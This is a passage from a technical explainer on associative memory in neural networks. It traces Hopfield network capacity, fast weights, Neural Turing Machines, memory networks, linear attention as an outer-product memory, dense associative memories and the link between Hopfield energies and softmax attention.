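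Stable states that nobody stored are called spurious states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, identified two main types besides the mirror images: mixtures and spin-glass states. In one kind of mixture, each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns. The result agrees with each pattern at about three quarters of the units, and it is stable in a large network that holds fewer than about $0.03N$ patterns. Mixtures can far outnumber memories, since a network of 1,000 units with 20 patterns has 9,120 ways to choose three patterns or their mirror images. Spin-glass states do not substantially resemble any stored pattern, and they exist however many patterns the network holds.

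Above about $0.051N$ patterns, the lowest spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories. This does not in itself prevent recall, because the network only moves downhill and stops at the first low point it reaches. But it means that we can't tell whether an answer is right by checking whether it has the lowest energy.

### Where the limit comes from

Hopfield explained the limit by comparing signal with noise. When the network is in stored pattern 1, the input to unit $i$ is

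$$h_i = (N-1)\,\xi_i^{1} + \sum_{\mu=2}^{n} \xi_i^{\mu} \Big( \sum_{j \neq i} \xi_j^{1}\,\xi_j^{\mu} \Big).$$

The first term is the signal, which holds the unit at its correct value. The second is crosstalk. For random patterns, it is a sum of $(n-1)(N-1)$ terms that are equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so its typical size is about $\sqrt{nN}$. The signal is therefore about $\sqrt{N/n}$ times as large as the crosstalk, the same ratio as in a matrix memory with random keys. A unit flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds it.

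Hopfield's 0/1 units have $\sqrt{2}$ times as much noise, relative to the signal, as ±1 units. For 100 units and ten patterns, he calculated a 0.91 per cent chance of error at each unit, so about 40 per cent of the patterns should have had no errors. In the simulation, 60 per cent had none.

This calculation covers only the first round of updates, and on its own it doesn't explain a sudden failure. For $\pm 1$ units with $0.14N$ patterns, it predicts that only 0.4 per cent of units will go wrong. But each wrong unit weakens the signal to the rest. Amit and colleagues worked out where the process ends, using methods from the physics of spin glasses. Let $m$ be the average product of the settled state and the stored pattern, so that $m = 1$ means perfect recall and $m = 0$ means no resemblance. Then

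$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\,r\,n/N}}\right),$$

where erf, the error function, comes from the bell curve of the noise. The factor $r$ measures how strongly the settled state resembles all the other stored patterns, compared with what chance would give. It exceeds 1 because units tend to go wrong in directions that suit those patterns, which adds to the crosstalk. If $r$ stayed at 1, the equation would allow recall of a sort up to $0.64N$ patterns. In fact $r$ rises to about 1.5 at $0.138N$, where $m$ is 0.967 and about 1.5 per cent of the units are wrong. Beyond that point the only solution is $m = 0$.

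Hopfield's $0.15N$ is close to $0.138N$ partly by luck. He got his figure from small networks of 0/1 units, which are noisier than $\pm 1$ units, and he noted that $\pm 1$ units could store twice as many patterns at a given accuracy.

Adding patterns past the limit makes all of them, old and new, irretrievable. Hopfield remedied this by keeping each connection strength within $\pm 3$. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network keeps only the most recent.

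### Why the capacity figures differ

The limit of $0.138N$ applies when recall may contain a few errors, about 1.5 per cent of units, or 15 in a network of 1,000. Proofs from the same period showed that if stored patterns must be exactly stable, the limit falls to about $N/(2\ln N)$, a vanishing fraction of $N$ in very large networks.

The stricter limit also follows from the signal-to-noise argument. The chance of an error at one unit falls roughly as $e^{-N/2n}$. Expecting fewer than one error among a pattern's $N$ units requires $N e^{-N/2n} < 1$, or $n < N/(2 \ln N)$. If all $n$ patterns must be free of errors, $nN$ units must be correct instead of $N$, which roughly doubles the logarithm and halves the capacity. McEliece and colleagues proved both limits in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987).

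The $0.138N$ result is less rigorous because Amit and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that does not provide a proof. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, reports a refined estimate of $0.1382N$ and a rigorous guarantee of only $0.113N$ from earlier work.

All these figures depend on the outer-product rule. Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist at Edinburgh, asked how many random patterns a network could hold with the best possible connections, whatever rule produced them. Mézard (1989) sets out the calculation in *The space of interactions in neural networks*. A pattern is stable if the input to every unit has the correct sign, so each pattern rules out some choices of a unit's incoming connections. If the connections need not be symmetric, each unit can be treated separately. Gardner calculated the fraction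 of all possible choices that remains as the number of patterns grows. In a very large network, this fraction reaches zero at $2N$ patterns.

| Connections | Standard of recall | Limit for large $N$ | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-product rule | All patterns exact | $N/(4 \ln N)$ | 36 |
| Outer-product rule | Most patterns exact | $N/(2 \ln N)$ | 72 |
| Outer-product rule | About 1.5% of units wrong | $0.138N$ | 138 |
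| Best possible | All patterns exact | $2N$ | 2,000 |

Gardner's limit shows how much capacity the simple rule leaves unused, but a working memory could not operate close to that limit. The calculation requires only that each pattern remain stable once the network is in it. For the network to recover patterns from damaged cues as well, each unit's input must have the correct sign by a comfortable margin, and a larger margin reduces the number of patterns the network can store. Algorithms that approach the limit, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, also have to go through the patterns repeatedly and correct errors, whereas the outer-product rule adds each pattern once.

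The table assumes random, unrelated patterns, which real data seldom resemble. In *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026), the network stores several noisy copies of each original pattern but not the original. It can still settle close to the original, and the number of originals it can recover depends on how many copies it has and how noisy they are.

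### Dense and sparse patterns

Hopfield's network stores far fewer patterns than Willshaw's. With 1,024 units it holds about 141 patterns, whereas Willshaw's net, with 1,024 input lines and 1,024 output lines, holds about 7,270 pairs in the same number of connections. Gripon, Heusel and colleagues proved in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2018) that the gap widens with size. Several kinds of network can store on the order of $N^2/(\log N)^2$ patterns when only about $\log N$ units are active in each pattern.

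But a sparse pattern contains much less information. One with ten active lines out of 1,024 contains about 78 bits, while a random pattern of $\pm 1$ values contains 1,024. Allowing for wrong units, Hopfield's network stores about 0.12 bits per connection and Willshaw's about 0.53. So Willshaw's network stores fifty times as many patterns but only about four times as many bits.

However, each of Hopfield's connections takes more storage than Willshaw's one-bit switches, because it is a whole number that needs between four and five bits to record when the network holds 141 patterns. The connections are symmetric, so only half of them need to be recorded, but even then the network stores about 0.05 bits per bit of hardware, a tenth of Willshaw's figure.

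Hopfield tried to save storage by keeping only the sign of each connection. A network of 100 units then worked best with about 13 patterns and stored about $N^2/8$ bits, or a quarter of a bit for each of its $N^2/2$ distinct connections. This saves storage only after learning has finished, because computing the signs requires the full sums.

Willshaw's 0.53 bits per connection is not directly comparable with Hopfield's figure either, because it applies to recall of a value from a separate key, with one false line permitted. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) analysed Willshaw's storage rule in a network that feeds its output back, as Hopfield's does. They let the number of active units vary between patterns and required stored patterns to be exactly stable. Under these conditions, the limit for very large networks is about 0.26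 bits per connection. Hopfield's network with exact recall stores $1/(2\ln N)$ bits per connection, which is 0.07 for 1,024 units and shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Sparse patterns therefore keep their advantage when recall must be exact.

### Graded units

Biologists and engineers doubted that real cells or circuits would behave like Hopfield's all-or-nothing units. Nerve cells and amplifiers respond by degrees, and they take time to do so. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, answered with a version in which each unit has an input level $u_i$ and an output $V_i = g(u_i)$, where $g$ is a smooth S-shaped curve between $-1$ and $+1$. With no outside input, the levels change according to

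$$C_i\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_j W_{ij}V_j - \frac{u_i}{R_i},$$

where $C_i$ and $R_i$ are the unit's electrical capacitance and resistance. The energy gains a second term:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}V_iV_j + \sum_i \frac{1}{R_i}\int_0^{V_i} g^{-1}(V)\,dV$$

Differentiating this, with symmetric connections, gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i C_i\,\frac{du_i}{dt}\,\frac{dV_i}{dt}.$$

Because $g$ always slopes upwards, a unit's input and output rise and fall together. Each product in the sum is therefore positive or zero, and the energy never rises. The units no longer need to update one at a time, since they all change smoothly at once. Hopfield concluded that a circuit of amplifiers, resistors and capacitors would work as an associative memory, as long as the amplifiers were fast enough.

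The steepness of the curve, called the gain, determines how closely the graded network matches the two-state network. At very high gain, $g$ is almost a step and the two networks have the same stable states. As the gain falls, the graded network's stable states move inwards from the extreme values, and some merge and disappear. Hopfield illustrates this with two units joined by a connection of strength 1. At a gain of 1.4, this network has two stable states, with both outputs at about 0.57 or both at about $-0.57$. At a gain below 1, both outputs decay to zero from any starting point, so the network stores nothing.

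## How did networks learn to write memories as they read?

In the memories of Willshaw, Kohonen and Hopfield, a person chose the patterns and a fixed rule stored them. The memory could not skip an unimportant item or find a better key for an important one. From the early 1990s, researchers trained networks to make these choices while reading a sequence. Some kept the matrix and let its entries change quickly, while others gave the network a separate table of slots, more like a computer's memory.

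### Two weights on each connection

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds the activity of its units, called the hidden state, back in at the next step. Whatever it remembers has to fit into that one vector. Fast weights store temporary information in the connections instead, which far outnumber the units.

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1981), Christoph von der Malsburg, at a Max Planck institute in Göttingen, proposed that synapses in the brain switch rapidly between conducting and not conducting, depending on correlations between the signals of the cells they join. The switching provides short-term memory, while slower changes to the synapses provide long-term memory. Von der Malsburg expected less crosstalk than in a conventional associative memory because connections that are useless at the moment are switched off.

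In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in a network two weights and used their sum as its strength. The slow weight changes gradually and holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight learns quickly and decays towards zero. Their network learned 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns. Training it on five new pairs alone then damaged its recall of the original 100. When they retrained it on only some of the original pairs, its recall of the rest at first improved almost as much as its recall of the retrained pairs, even when they retrained it on only ten.

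This happens because knowledge of each pair is spread over many connections. Learning the five new pairs moves the weights away from values that work for all 100 old ones, and correcting any old pair tends to move them back. The effect depends on overlap between the input patterns, which also causes crosstalk in a matrix memory. With orthogonal inputs, practising one pair would not improve recall of another.

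Slow weights alone could produce this recovery, but they would overwrite the five new pairs. A correction held in fast weights fades, and the new pairs return. The network still had no control over what it stored. The experimenters supplied the correct answers, and back-propagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error, changed both sets of weights.

### One network that writes another's weights

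Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, trained a network to write the memories. His system has a slow network and a fast network, which both receive the input $x_t$ at each step. The fast network produces the answer, and the slow network produces changes to the fast network's weights.

The most direct design gives the slow network one output for every fast weight, but a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would then need 10,000 of them. Schmidhuber's alternative needs 200. The slow network outputs one number for each input of the fast network, which together form a key $k_t$, and one for each output, which form a value $v_t$. The weight between an input and an output changes by the product of their two numbers:

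$$y_t = W_{t-1}\,x_t, \qquad W_t = \sigma\!\left(W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that kept each weight between 0 and 1 in the experiments. Apart from $\sigma$, this is the update used to store pairs in an outer-product memory.

The slow network learns which keys and values to produce by gradient descent, without being given the correct ones. An answer late in the sequence depends on the fast weights, which depend on what the slow network wrote earlier, and every step in between is a smooth function. Training can therefore calculate how a small change to any slow weight would have altered the error, and adjust the slow weights to reduce it. This favours writing whatever is useful later. Schmidhuber credited a 1990 paper by Möller and Thrun with essentially the same equation for changing the fast weights, and added an exact method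 for training the system on sequences.

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments. In the first, the system read a stream of events A, B and C, and had to switch its output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A. The design that used products of keys and values learned this within 800 time steps, and the design with one output per weight learned it within 300. The second experiment was about a driver who parks in one of three places. A signal for the parking place appeared for a single step among random distracting inputs, and the system later had to name the place when a unit called "WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?" became active. It learned this within 6,000 steps, but Schmidhuber reported this result only for the design with one output per weight.

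In both tasks, the fast network had just three weights and did not have to keep several overlapping pairs apart. The experiments showed that gradient descent can teach a network when and what to write, but they did not test how much such a memory can hold.

The 1992 journal paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presented possible storage savings as a main advantage, since a single weight may replace a whole unit. *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993) introduced a recurrent version and also discussed "internal spotlights of attention".

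### Fast weights that store hidden states

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, returned to a fixed storage rule but put it inside a trained recurrent network. After each step, the network adds the outer product of its hidden state $h_t$ with itself to a fast-weight matrix:

$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^{\top}$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5. The hidden state is both key and value, so this is an auto-associative memory like Hopfield's, except that old patterns fade. The slow weights do not control whether a state is stored, but training them shapes the states themselves.

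To compute the next hidden state, the network first combines the new input with the previous state. It then passes the result through the fast weights a few times, with the input held constant, so that the state can settle. Each pass adds

$$A_t h = \eta \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-\tau}\, h_\tau\,(h_\tau \cdot h)$$

to the input of the units. The right-hand side is a sum of past hidden states, each weighted by its match with the current one and by how recent it is. Ba and colleagues described this as a kind of attention to the recent past.

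The equation also makes it possible to simulate the network without building the matrix. The simulation can store the past hidden states and compare the current state with each one, which takes less work when the sequence has fewer steps than the network has units. For 11 characters and 20 units, the stored states contain 220 numbers and the matrix contains 400.

They tested recall with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", in which each letter is a key and the digit after it is its value. The question marks mark the start of a query, here the final "c", so the correct answer is 9. The pairings are random in every string, so the slow weights cannot learn them in advance. An auto-associative memory can still solve the task because the hidden state after "c9" can contain traces of both characters. When "c" returns, it partly matches that state and can retrieve the rest of it, including the 9. By then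 the stored state has faded to about two thirds of its original strength.

Ba and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 strings. They compared fast weights with a plain recurrent network and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose trained gates control what its state keeps. They also included an LSTM with an associative memory of another kind. The error rates were:

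| Model | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| LSTM with associative memory | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Recurrent network with fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

In a string with four pairs, picking one of the four digits at random would give the wrong answer 67.5 per cent of the time. The smallest networks without fast weights did only slightly better. But a 20-unit network with fast weights has more memory than one without, because it can also write to a 20-by-20 matrix. With 100 units, the ordinary LSTM made no errors either.

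Ba and colleagues called this a toy task to which their method was very well suited. The advantage was smaller when networks classified handwritten digits from a series of small patches. With 50 units, the network with fast weights had an error rate of 7.21 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the LSTM. With 200 units, the rates were 0.85 and 1.10 per cent.

### The Neural Turing Machine

A separate table avoids crosstalk in storage by giving each item its own row, but it is hard to train a network to use one. Choosing one row out of many is an all-or-nothing step, so a small change in the network's weights usually doesn't change the result, which leaves gradient descent without information about how to adjust them. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) solved this in *Neural Turing Machines* by having the network read from every row at once, to different degrees.

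Their system has a controller, which is an ordinary neural network, and a memory of 128 rows with 20 numbers each. To look something up by content, the controller produces a query $q$ (Graves and colleagues called it a key) and a positive number $\beta$. Row $m_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta \cos(q, m_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(\beta \cos(q, m_j)\right)}$$

where the cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. The system returns $\sum_i w_i m_i$, an average of the rows. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply the average favours the best match, as the length of the query does in a Transformer.

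Writing uses the same kind of weights. For each row, the controller partly erases the old contents and adds new ones:

$$m_i \leftarrow m_i \odot (1 - w_i e) + w_i a$$

Here $e$ specifies which components to erase, $a$ is the vector to add, and $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. If the weights are concentrated on one row, the other rows hardly change.

Lookup by content compares the query with the stored rows, so on its own it can complete a pattern but cannot return a different one. The controller can also move by position, shifting the weights from the previous step or from a content lookup to neighbouring rows. A final operation sharpens the weights, which would otherwise blur after repeated shifts.

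Graves and colleagues called one of their tests "associative recall". The network reads a list of items, then one of the items again, and must output the item that came next in the list. Each item is three random six-bit vectors, with markers between items. Completing "Mrs" with "Dursley" is the same task with words as items. The training lists had two to six items.

The Neural Turing Machine made almost no errors after about 30,000 training lists, while an LSTM still made some after a million. The LSTM had about 1.3 million trained weights, compared with 147,000 for the fastest-learning Neural Turing Machine. That version also worked on longer lists than those used in training. It was nearly perfect with 12 items, and with 15 its average error was below 1 bit, compared with 18 bits for guessing the whole answer.

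Graves and colleagues examined the memory during one test to see how the network did this. At the marker after each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of that item into a row. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same summary, found the matching row by content and shifted forward by one, to the row where the next item began. The network had learned to combine lookup and shift in this way through gradient descent, without instruction.

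Other groups adopted the test. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) used it in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* on a variant of the Neural Turing Machine in which each memory row has a trained address vector separate from its contents. Later benchmarks kept the name "associative recall", although many use pairs of symbols, as Ba and colleagues did.

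### Memory networks

Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, used slots to answer questions and stored as many as 14 million sentences. Given "Where is the milk now?", their network first retrieves "Joe left the milk". It then uses the question and that sentence to retrieve "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office". The network picks the best match each time, so its training data had to label the sentences that supported each answer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for these labels by replacing the best match with a softmax average. They also gave each sentence one vector for matching and another for output. When a question depended on two sentences, a second lookup reduced the error rate from 62 to 15.6 per cent. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*,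 built the two vectors from different text. The key might represent "Blade Runner directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". On questions about films, this raised accuracy from 78.5 to 93.9 per cent when the facts came from a database, and from 69.9 to 76.2 per cent when they came from Wikipedia articles.

### Attention without the softmax

By 2016, some trained networks wrote to a matrix and others kept a list of keys and values. The Transformer's attention also uses a list. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a matrix can replace the list if the softmax is removed.

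Consider the third token of a text. Without the softmax, the weight on each value is simply the dot product of its key with the query, so the head's output is

$$o_3 = v_1 (k_1 \cdot q_3) + v_2 (k_2 \cdot q_3) + v_3 (k_3 \cdot q_3).$$

A dot product $k \cdot q$ is the same as the matrix product $k^{\top} q$. The query therefore appears at the right-hand end of every term, and one can take it outside the brackets:

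$$o_3 = \left(v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top} + v_3 k_3^{\top}\right) q_3 = W_3\, q_3$$

The matrix $W_3$ does not depend on the query, so the network can build it as it reads, starting from a matrix of zeros:

$$W_1 = v_1 k_1^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = W_1 + v_2 k_2^{\top}, \qquad W_3 = W_2 + v_3 k_3^{\top}$$

After each addition, the network can discard the key and the value. The same steps work for any number of tokens. At token $t$, the update is $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$ and the output is $W_t q_t$.

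Take the three tokens "Mrs", "Dursley", "Mrs", treating "Dursley" as a single token. Suppose that an earlier layer has told each position which token came before it, and that the key describes this preceding token while the value describes the token itself:

| Position | Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | $(0,\ 1)$, for the start of the text | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| 2 | Dursley | $(1,\ 0)$, for "Mrs" | $(0,\ 1)$ |
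| 3 | Mrs | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, for "Dursley" | $(1,\ 0)$ |

The matrix after three tokens is

$$W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the third position, the network looks up what followed "Mrs", so the query is $(1,\ 0)$. The matrix returns $(0.6,\ 1)$, which is the value for "Dursley" plus 0.6 of the value for "Mrs". The list gives the same answer, since the dot products of the query with the three keys are 0, 1 and 0.6. The unwanted 0.6 is crosstalk, which arises because the keys for "Mrs" and "Dursley" overlap.

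This memory stores and recalls patterns exactly as the matrix memory that Kohonen described in 1972 did. Kohonen's memory associated patterns that it was given, whereas here trained weights produce the keys, values and queries. Schmidhuber's 1991 system also produced its own keys and values, but it passed the matrix through $\sigma$ after every update and used the input directly as the query. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing earlier that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s. This equivalence does not show that the Transformer's designers drew on that work.

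With the softmax in place, the regrouping fails. The exponential applies to each $k_i \cdot q_t$ as a whole, so the query no longer separates from the keys, and the network has to keep the list. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues got round this by replacing $\exp(k \cdot q)$ with a product $\phi(k) \cdot \phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each vector separately. The matrix then stores $\phi(k_i)$ in place of $k_i$, and a running sum of the transformed keys, $z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \phi(k_i)$, makes the weights add up to 1:

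$$o_t = \frac{W_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}$$

In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already trained a network in some runs without the softmax in its memory layers at first, putting it back once progress stopped. This helped training avoid poor solutions, and on one task it cut the error rate from 53.6 to 1.6 per cent. Without the softmax, each lookup was mathematically equivalent to reading from an outer-product memory, although the network still stored its sentences as a list.

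Simple addition also makes it hard to correct an entry. If "Mrs Weasley" appears later in the passage, the network adds a second value to the matrix under the key for "Mrs", and the next query for "Mrs" returns the sum of the values for "Dursley" and "Weasley". Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced addition with the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the desired value and what the memory already returns for that key.

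## In what sense is attention an associative memory?

Linear attention is an outer-product memory, but the proof of this fails for softmax attention. Another derivation keeps the softmax. It starts from the energy function of Hopfield's network, makes it steeper in two stages, and arrives at an update formula that matches the one in an attention head. The match is close to exact for a single lookup. The rest of Hopfield's theory is much harder to carry over, because attention does not repeat the update until the state stops changing, it matches queries against keys but returns values, and its list of stored keys and values grows with the text.

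### Steeper energies

In Hopfield's network, each stored pattern lowers the energy in proportion to the square of its dot product with the current state. With 1,000 units, a perfectly matching pattern has a dot product of 1,000, while an unrelated one typically has a dot product of about 32. The squares are 1,000,000 and about 1,000, so a few hundred unrelated patterns can blur the low point around the right one. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, identified this as the reason for the network's small capacity and replaced the square with a steeper function:

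$$E = -\sum_i F(x_i \cdot s), \qquad F(z) = z^n$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th stored pattern, $s$ is the state, and $n$ is now an exponent. Setting $n = 2$ gives Hopfield's network again. With $n = 3$, the two contributions become a billion and about 32,000, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to disrupt recall.

The capacity follows from the same signal-to-noise argument as before. If one unit flips while the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern's own term changes by about $2nN^{n-1}$. The other $P$ patterns add a random change with a typical size of $2n\sqrt{(2n-3)!!\,P\,N^{n-1}}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The two become comparable when $P$ is of order $N^{n-1}$. For recall without errors, the limit is

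$$P \approx \frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 units, this capacity is 72 patterns with $n = 2$, about 24,000 with $n = 3$ and about 4.8 million with $n = 4$. Krotov and Hopfield acknowledged that similar higher-order memories with the same growth in capacity date from the 1980s.

They also gave an example in which three units store the four rows of the exclusive-or table, where the third unit is $+1$ only when the first two differ. With $n = 2$, all eight states have the same energy, so the network cannot recall anything. With $n = 3$, the energy is $24\,s_1 s_2 s_3$, which equals $-24$ for the four stored rows and $+24$ for the other four states.

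The extra capacity requires extra connections. Multiplying out the cube gives a separate connection for every group of three units, or about 167 million for 1,000 units, compared with 500,000 for pairs. Both versions store about 0.14 bits per connection. Storing the patterns themselves and calculating the dot products when needed takes less memory, since 24,000 patterns have only 24 million entries. A neural network can do this with one hidden unit per pattern and ordinary connections between pairs of units, but its capacity then grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design that avoids this limit. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) combines steeper energies with the sparse patterns that helped Willshaw's net, which raises the number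 of patterns to the order of $N^n/(\log N)^n$.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential, $F(z) = e^z$. They proved that a large network can then store almost $2^{N/2}$ random patterns, the square root of the number of possible states. The guarantee is weaker for damaged cues. If a fraction $\rho$ of the cue's units are wrong, the number of patterns must stay below $e^{\alpha N}$, with

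$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(2-2\rho)\ln(2-2\rho) + 2\rho \ln(2\rho)\right].$$

The capacity falls quickly as the cue gets worse. For 100 units, the formula gives about $10^{15}$ patterns with perfect cues, $10^8$ when ten units are wrong, and 700 when 25 are wrong. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the proof is for very large networks.

### From the energy to the softmax

These networks have units with only two states, which makes them hard to train by gradient descent. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let both the state and the patterns take any real values. They took the logarithm of the exponential energy and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit. Apart from a constant, their energy is

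$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i \exp(\beta\, x_i \cdot s) + \frac{1}{2}\, s \cdot s,$$

where the positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the network favours the best match.

Call the logarithmic part $L(s)$, so that $E(s) = \frac{1}{2}s\cdot s - L(s)$. The slope of $L$ is an average of the stored patterns with softmax weights. Since $L$ curves upwards, it never lies below its tangent. If we replace $L$ with its tangent at the current state, we therefore get a bowl-shaped function that is never lower than the energy and touches it at that state. The bottom of the bowl is at the slope of $L$. Moving there cannot raise the energy, and the update is

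$$s^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top} s),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns. (Ramsauer and colleagues write $\xi$ for the state.) Each part has a counterpart in an attention head:

| Ramsauer's network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| State $s$ | Query $q_t$ |
| Stored pattern $x_i$ | Key $k_i$ |
| $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ |
| Softmax weight on pattern $i$ | Attention weight $a_{t,i}$ |
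| Weighted average of the stored patterns | Weighted average of the values |

Only the last row differs. The network is auto-associative and returns a mixture of the same patterns it compared with the state, while attention compares the query with keys and returns values. Ramsauer and colleagues remove this difference by multiplying the network's output by another matrix, which makes every value a transformed key. They then switch to the Transformer's usual value matrix, which acts on the token's whole vector rather than on its key.

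That last substitution allows a value to contain information that its key lacks. In a passage with both "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs Weasley", a head that looks up what followed "Mrs" needs the same key for both surnames but different values, and no matrix can turn one key into two values. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes attention as the hetero-associative version of Ramsauer's network. Attention still matches the query by the same formula, but the energy function describes only a state made of keys, not the output.

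### A mixed cue again

The softmax also changes how a memory handles an ambiguous cue like the one Hopfield used against linear memories. Suppose a query matches two orthonormal keys (orthogonal and of length one) by 0.6 and 0.4. A linear memory returns the two values in those proportions. Softmax weights depend on $\beta$:

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | 0.60 | 0.40 |
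| Softmax, $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, $\beta = 3$ | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Softmax, $\beta = 20$ | 0.98 | 0.02 |

As with Ann and Ben, the softmax separates the two values better than the linear memory only if $\beta$ is large enough.

If the two keys are also the stored patterns, we can feed the output back in as the next state, as in Ramsauer's network. With $\beta = 3$, repeating this step moves the weights from 0.65 and 0.35 to about 0.93 and 0.07, where they stop. With $\beta = 1$, the weights move towards 0.5 and 0.5, so the output approaches an even mix of the two patterns. The network recovers one of these patterns only if $\beta$ is greater than 2.

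Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three states in which the network can settle: near a single pattern, near the average of a group of similar patterns (a metastable state), or near the average of all patterns. They examined heads in BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, by counting how many tokens made up 90 per cent of the attention weight. For many heads in the lower layers, this was more than half of the tokens in the text. Heads mostly behaved like metastable states, averaging over groups of tokens more often than retrieving a single one.

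### The capacity theorem

For Ramsauer and colleagues, a pattern counts as stored if it has a surrounding region from which every starting point leads to the same final state, and this region does not overlap with any other pattern's. They consider random patterns with $d$ components, all of length $K\sqrt{d-1}$, so that $K$ is the typical size of a component. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least

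$$\sqrt{p}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

patterns, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $K$, $d$ and $p$.

The growth is exponential in $d$, but the guaranteed number of patterns can still be small. One of the paper's examples has $d = 20$, $K = 3$, $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.001$, which gives $c \approx 3.15$ and a guarantee of about seven patterns. Another has $d = 75$ and $K = 1$, which gives about 11. For the original Transformer's 64-dimensional keys, with $K = 3$, the formula guarantees about 1.7 million patterns if $\beta = 1$, but only about eight with the Transformer's $\beta$ of $1/8$. These are minimums, and the real capacity may be much higher. The guarantee depends strongly on $\beta$ and on the length of the keys, which training controls.

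The theorem also assumes random patterns, whereas the keys in a text are related to one another. For a particular set of patterns, the separation $\Delta_i$ is a more useful quantity. It is the difference between a pattern's dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern. If the query is close enough to the pattern, the error after one update falls exponentially with $\beta\Delta_i$.

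### Attention as kernel regression

The attention formula also appears in statistics, without any energy function. Suppose someone knows the prices of ten houses and wants to estimate the price of another. A simple method is to average the known prices, giving more weight to houses that are more like the new one. This is called Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, and the kernel is the function that turns resemblance into weight. Poggio matches it to attention by treating the known houses as keys, their prices as values and the new house as the query.

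The usual kernel is Gaussian and depends on distance, while attention uses a dot product. For keys and queries of length one, the squared distance is

$$\|q - k_i\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q \cdot k_i,$$

and so

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-k_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when we make the weights add up to 1. The two formulas then give identical weights if $\sigma^2 = 1/\beta$. Only the keys need to have equal lengths, because the factor that depends on the query's length also cancels. Ordinary Transformers do not enforce equal key lengths. If two keys make the same angle with the query and have positive dot products with it, the longer key gets more weight.

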